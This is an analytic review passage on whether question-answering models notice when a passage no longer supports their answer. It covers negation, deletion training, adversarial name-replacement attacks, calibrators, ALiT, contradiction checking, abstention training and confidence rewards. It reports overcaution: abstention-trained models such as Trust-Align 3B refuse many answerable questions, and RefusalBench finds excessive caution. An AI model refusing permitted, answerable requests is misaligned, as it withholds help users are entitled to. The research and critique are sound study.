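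The SQuAD 2.0 model almost never repeated its answer, but it could do this without understanding negation. Crowdworkers seem to have used "n't" and "never" mostly to make questions unanswerable, so a model could learn to abstain whenever it saw either word. That rule fails on the Bills passage, because the "not" is in the passage and the question hasn't changed.

Without this accident, negation can have little effect. For the model trained on Natural Questions, adding a harmless word such as "really" to the questions lowered the score by 5.9 points, more than negation did.

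Sen and Saffari also found that models recognized fewer unanswerable questions when the question shared more words with the passage. A negated passage keeps nearly all of those shared words, so it is likely to be a hard case for a model that learned to abstain by training on SQuAD 2.0.

### Training on deleted passages

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained their models on intact and altered stories together. The models learned to give the usual answer when the supporting sentence was present and to answer "unknown" when it was missing. As in their deletion test, the altered stories ended with the bare answer.

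Before this training, the models gave the original answer to about half of the altered CoQA questions. The table shows the results after training, as percentages. The last column covers stories that end with the supporting sentence, where fewer than 1% of questions should be answered "unknown".

| Model | Original answer, bare answer put back | Original answer, answer in a new sentence | "Unknown" despite support |
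|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 5.4 | 36.3 | 7.9 |
| BERT-large | 5.1 | 32.9 | 7.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| XLNet-base | 6.4 | 22.2 | 10.9 |
| XLNet-large | 5.5 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

All six models did well on the kind of deletion they had seen in training. They differed when the answer appeared in a fluent new sentence, which the training had never included. The two RoBERTa models still nearly always abstained, but BERT-base gave the original answer 36% of the time, down only from 44%. BERT had probably learned in part to react to a stray word at the end of the story. The same training carried over much better on HotpotQA, where no model gave the original answer more than 2.4% of the time when it appeared in a new sentence.

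Performance dropped moderately on stories that contained the support for the answer. XLNet-large answered "unknown" to 10.7% of the questions about these stories, up from 2.6%, and its exact-match score fell from 78.5 to 74.1. RoBERTa-large's score fell by less than a point.

The training also changed the vector for the special marker that helps a model decide whether to abstain. On CoQA, the similarity between the vectors before and after deleting the supporting evidence fell from at least 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.55. Cutting only the text after the supporting sentence still left the vector almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.94 or higher. The vector had therefore become sensitive to the missing evidence, or at least to the bare answer left in its place.

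Chaturvedi and colleagues report that none of this made a significant difference on their negated stories. That isn't surprising, because the models had learned to say "unknown" when a sentence was missing, while the negation test required them to switch from "yes" to "no" when a sentence had changed.

Training on negated stories would be the obvious next step, but it would have required far more stories than the researchers had rewritten by hand. They also worried that simply inserting "not" would disrupt a story's flow and give the model a superficial clue. The football reports show that such training can work when a program writes the examples.

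### Training on altered questions

Welbl and colleagues added altered questions to the training data of the models they had attacked. If Ω is the ordinary data and Ω′ is a set of altered questions with the label "no answer", the total loss is

L_total = L(Ω) + λ · L(Ω′)

where L penalizes the model for giving the correct label a low probability, and λ sets how much the altered questions count. The researchers tried two ways of choosing Ω′. Data augmentation replaces names in the questions at random. Adversarial training runs the attack itself and uses the questions that succeed in raising the model's confidence in its old answer. In both cases, they kept updating Ω′ as the model changed.

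The table gives results, in percent, for BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0 with the larger search budget. For the "new names" column, the attack used only names that were not available as replacements during training.

| Training | Attack success, same names | Attack success, new names | F1, answerable questions | Correct abstention, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.7 | 51.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
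| Data augmentation | 18.9 | 20.7 | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| Adversarial training | 28.3 | 23.8 | 76.4 | 77.1 |

Both methods helped, and the improvement carried over to new names. Random replacements worked better than the carefully chosen ones, perhaps because adversarial training fits the model too closely to particular attacks.

New names are still an easy test of whether the training generalizes, because the kind of edit stays the same. The program chose among thousands of names, most of which don't occur in any given passage. A model could therefore learn to abstain whenever a name in the question is missing from the passage. That rule would work for "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to?" but not for the negated Bills passage, which still contains every name in the question.

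Welbl and colleagues conclude that the better defense doesn't sacrifice overall performance, since the total F1 score stayed at 76.5. But this is because about half of the test questions are unanswerable, so the gain on those balanced a loss of almost 5 points on the answerable ones. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, data augmentation would lower the total from about 77 to 73. (On NewsQA, it cut attack success from 37.3% to 20.8% with no loss on answerable questions.)

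Data augmentation also made a model less dependent on matching the answer type. In a separate test, the researchers trained BERT-base on passages with only one phrase of the right type, such as a single date for a question about a date, and tested it on passages with several such phrases. Data augmentation raised the F1 score from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers. Training on a mixture of both kinds of passage gave 81.7 and 80.5, so augmentation closed about a third of the gap between single-phrase and mixed training.

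They came closest to altering the passage in a test that adds a misleading sentence resembling the question. Data augmentation raised BERT-large's F1 score on this test from 66.0 to 70.3. This is some evidence that training on altered questions helps with changes to the passage, but the added sentence leaves the original answer correct, so the model should still give that answer.

### Calibrators trained on conflicting passages

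Chen and colleagues left the question-answering model alone and retrained the calibrator, which decides whether to show its answer to the user. They wanted it to withhold an answer when the passages disagreed. For each question that Fusion-in-Decoder had answered correctly, they paired the original passages with a conflicting set. They created the conflicts in three ways:

- They replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it.
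- They mixed in passages that supported the answer to another reading of the question, using a dataset called AmbigQA.
- They combined passages from the 2018 and 2021 versions of Wikipedia for questions whose answer had changed, using a dataset called SituatedQA.

The table shows their accuracy figures, in percent. The "ordinary" column uses unedited passages and includes questions the model got wrong.

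| Calibrator's training | Ordinary | Replaced answers | AmbigQA | SituatedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer probability only) | 66.3 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Original calibrator | 62.9 | 12.6 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 22.1 |
| Replaced answers | 63.6 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 28.6 | 51.1 |
| AmbigQA | 59.8 | 42.2 | 87.9 | 79.8 | 67.4 |
| SituatedQA | 59.1 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 92.9 | 57.4 |
| All three | 64.6 | 98.2 | 54.5 | 72.6 | 72.5 |

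Each calibrator did well on its own kind of conflict and usually much worse on the others. The clearest case is the calibrator trained on replaced answers, which scored 98.6% on those passages but only 13.6% on AmbigQA. Training on more realistic conflicts transferred better, even with fewer examples. Training on about 5,000 AmbigQA questions gave 79.8% on SituatedQA, compared with 28.6% from about 36,000 questions with replaced answers.

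Combining the three raised the average from 22% to 72%, but this weights the 55 SituatedQA questions and the 8,700 ordinary ones equally. On ordinary passages, the gain was less than 2 points, and the plain answer probability still did slightly better.

The low scores are also strange. Each conflict test contains equal numbers of cases where the calibrator should accept and reject an answer, so always accepting would score 50%. If the 4.5% score is ordinary accuracy, the calibrator was wrong almost every time. Chen and colleagues may instead have counted a question as correct only if the calibrator made the right decision for both sets of passages, or they may have scored only the conflicting sets. In the second case, the figures wouldn't measure how often the new calibrators rejected well-supported answers.

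The retrained calibrators were not tested on passages with negated verbs. Training on one kind of conflict carried over poorly to another, so there is little reason to expect them to work on these passages. The calibrators had learned to detect a second answer, and a negation such as "did not win" doesn't introduce one.

### A larger correction for a more confident answer

Yoon and colleagues found that the word "not" often shifts a model's logits too little to change its answer, so they designed a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It amplifies this shift until a different answer scores highest by a large enough margin.

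Let z(x) be the model's logits for the first token of its answer to question x, and let x′ be the negated question. The exaggerated logits are

z̃ = z(x) + β · [z(x′) − z(x)], with β ≥ 1

At β = 1, these are the model's own logits for the negated question. Let m be the gap between the two highest logits for the original question, which measures how strongly the model preferred its original answer. ALiT uses the smallest β at which another token's logit exceeds the original token's by at least α·m, where α is a fixed setting. A stronger original preference therefore requires a larger margin.

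Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 8 for the original question and "Paris" has 2, so m = 6. With "not" added, Madrid falls to 5 and Paris rises to 4, so the model still answers "Madrid". If α = 0.5, Paris has to lead by 3. This requires β = 1.8, which puts Madrid at 2.6 and Paris at 5.6. If Madrid had started at 4, the same change would have put Paris ahead by 3, and β would stay at 1.

Softmax turns the exaggerated logits into a target distribution p̃, and training moves the model's distribution p_θ toward it. The loss is the average over the training questions of

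D_KL(p_θ(· | x′) ‖ p̃) + λ · L_orig

The first term measures how far the model's distribution for the negated question is from the target. L_orig penalizes changes to the model's answers when there is no negation.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated PopQA questions and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a chosen alternative. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the unwanted answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns cover five datasets outside the training data.

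| Method | Changed answer, PopQA | New answer of the right type, PopQA | Diversity, PopQA | Changed answer, other datasets | New answer of the right type, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 46.9 | 96.6 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 97.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 100.0 | 8.0 | 86.5 | 99.1 |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.9 | 54.0 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 57.7 |
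| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 99.2 | 52.6 |

ALiT changed the answer slightly less often than the other methods, but it avoided their side effects. After unlikelihood training or DPO, about half of the new answers were of the wrong type. Supervised fine-tuning kept the answers to the right type but taught the model to repeat the same few alternatives. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer, so a score of 8 means one answer made up about 92% of the responses of each type.

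A stock answer fails when it is the one the model should avoid. In those cases, supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of changed answers from 34% to 19%. Yoon and colleagues report that ALiT raised it to 40%, and to 67% when the stock answer differed from the original. These figures are hard to reconcile with ALiT's overall rates of 85% and 97%, which should fall between 40% and 67% if they describe the same test. ALiT had little effect on general ability, with the average score on four standard benchmarks falling from 78.0 to 77.7.

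The rise from 47% to 85% on other datasets is impressive, but the questions there were still negated, and ALiT doesn't train a model to abstain. It also sets its target only for the first token. If a model splits "1995" into the tokens "19" and "95", the correction would make every year starting with "19" less likely, not just 1995.

### Checking the answer against the passage

Another approach is to let the model answer as usual and have a second model check whether the passage supports the answer. *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (Fortier-Dubois and Rosati, 2022) uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

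In their system, one model answers the question and another combines the question and answer into a statement. For example, "What is the most abundant metal in the Earth crust?" and "Copper" become "The most abundant metal in the Earth crust is copper." The inference model then compares this statement with the passage. A simple formula, fitted to 100 examples, combines the entailment and contradiction scores with the first model's confidence. The system gives only its highest-ranked answers.

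The table shows F1 scores for the top 20% of answers from BERT-large, which was trained on the original SQuAD and so had never learned to abstain.

| Test set | Confidence only | With entailment | With contradiction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 99.0 | 92.4 | 98.8 | 98.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30.5 | 37.6 | 36.1 | 37.6 |
| SQuAD with misleading sentences | 39.8 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Average of seven datasets | 72.8 | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 |

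The check helped most on SQuAD 2.0, where lost support matters most, and slightly lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD. Even so, 38 is a very low score for a system's most trusted answers. Answers to randomly chosen SQuAD 2.0 questions should score about 45, if half of the questions are answerable and the model does as well on those as on ordinary SQuAD. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati don't explain the low score, so the improvement is easier to interpret than the scores.

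They argue that detecting contradiction is useful for safety because a system can reject an answer that contradicts the passage, even when it isn't clear what the passage supports. This works for the negated Bills passage. But if someone deletes the sentence about the 1995 title or changes "won" to "might win", the passage no longer contradicts the answer "1995", so checking only for contradiction would miss the problem. Catching those edits requires the entailment score.

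Inference models can also take shortcuts. *Using Natural Language Relations between Answer Choices for Machine Comprehension* (2020) reports that the model in its experiments often predicted entailment when two texts shared many words, and contradiction when it saw "not", even when neither label was correct. With the negated Bills passage, the shared words would favor entailment and the "not" would favor contradiction. If the "not" has the stronger effect, the system rejects "1995", but it might also reject that answer when the passage reads "The 1995 Bills won the AFC East but did not reach the Super Bowl."

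Newer language models may be better checkers, since Qwen3-8B correctly judged nearly all the simple claims in Doan and colleagues' experiment. But Fortier-Dubois and Rosati didn't test negated passages, and a fair test would also need sentences where the "not" is irrelevant, like the one about the Super Bowl.

### Abstention training in retrieval systems

Recent work trains language models to decline when the retrieved passages aren't sufficient. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on flawed passages and found both overconfidence and excessive caution. On tasks with several documents, even the leading models of the time correctly judged whether to refuse in less than half of cases. Size and longer reasoning didn't help, but the researchers conclude that training can help.

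It is difficult to train a model to refuse only the questions it lacks the information to answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measures whether models answer when they have the information and abstain when they don't, using 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The 27 models tested had access to a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, which contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about features that the wiki documented later. One question is how much protection copper horse armor gives, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. A model should say that it lacks the information, and claiming that copper horse armor doesn't exist doesn't count as abstaining.

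They took three models that other researchers had trained to abstain and compared each with the general model it was built from. The training made all three abstain more often on the unanswerable questions and attempt fewer of the answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B, which learned to answer only from retrieved documents, abstained correctly 89.3% of the time, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Poor retrieval can't explain most of these refusals, because the search returned the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions.

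Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, 100 of them unanswerable, and its base model attempts 97% of the answerable ones, which is the average for the general models. Switching to Trust-Align 3B would prevent about 54 unsupported responses but add about 480 refusals of answerable questions. The switch is worthwhile only if an unsupported response does at least nine times as much harm as a needless refusal. That may be true in medicine, but it is presumably not true for most users of a *Minecraft* assistant.

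Thakur and colleagues conclude that such training moves a model along the existing trade-off instead of improving it. Gemma 4 31B, a larger general model, achieved a better balance, abstaining correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions while attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones.

One of the three specially trained models was Abstain-R1, which also has 3 billion parameters. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training favors those with high rewards. They rewarded it both for abstaining and for correctly stating what information was missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that the model abstained better and still performed well on answerable questions. On the *Minecraft* questions, however, it too attempted fewer answerable questions than its base model, so the paper's result on answerable questions didn't carry over.

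Abstention can also depend on the instructions in the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend always including it in the system prompt. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that abstention training in earlier research often failed to carry over to other subjects, and that later fine-tuning could undo it.

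Asking a model to check its own evidence can make it less likely to abstain when it should. Thakur and colleagues let models judge whether the retrieved passages were sufficient and request up to two more searches. Correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4% on average, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, first abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The extra text may partly explain the drop, because retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also reduced abstention in a test of 11 models.

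### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can also train the confidence score and leave the decision about abstaining to the user or another program. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model state its confidence p after each answer and used this reward:

- 2p − p² if the answer is correct
- −p² if it is wrong

If the answer has probability q of being correct, the expected reward is

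q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

The expected reward is highest when p = q, so a model does best by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then q², so the model also earns more by choosing answers that are more likely to be right.

The training reduced expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

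But like Chen and colleagues' original calibrator, this reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on whether a passage supports it. To teach the model to notice lost support, developers would have to train it on altered passages and count the original answer as wrong.

*NOVA* (2026) comes closer to this by including retrieved passages when it trains models to state their confidence. It sorts the passages by whether they support the correct answer, support a wrong one, are on topic but lack enough information, or are irrelevant. The negated Bills passage would belong with the on-topic passages that lack information, although it denies the answer rather than omitting it. *When to Trust* (2026) changes the prompt instead. It asks counterfactual questions about the retrieved evidence and the model's reasoning, then rescores the candidate answers. This reduced overconfidence on two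 sets of questions about facts in a database without lowering accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker for uncertainty while it was still reasoning. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%.

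Average accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5% with training, probably because more responses ended with an answer in the required format rather than because the model reasoned better. The share of responses that did so rose from 58.9% to 99.9%, while accuracy among them was about 30% before training and 29% after.

The marker was more useful as a warning. Together with a small classifier that read the model's internal state, it flagged 88% of wrong answers for another search, up from 15%, and 83% of the flagged answers were wrong. For the Bills question, another search might find an unedited passage about the 1995 title. If the search finds only related passages, the *Minecraft* results suggest the model may become more likely to answer without support.
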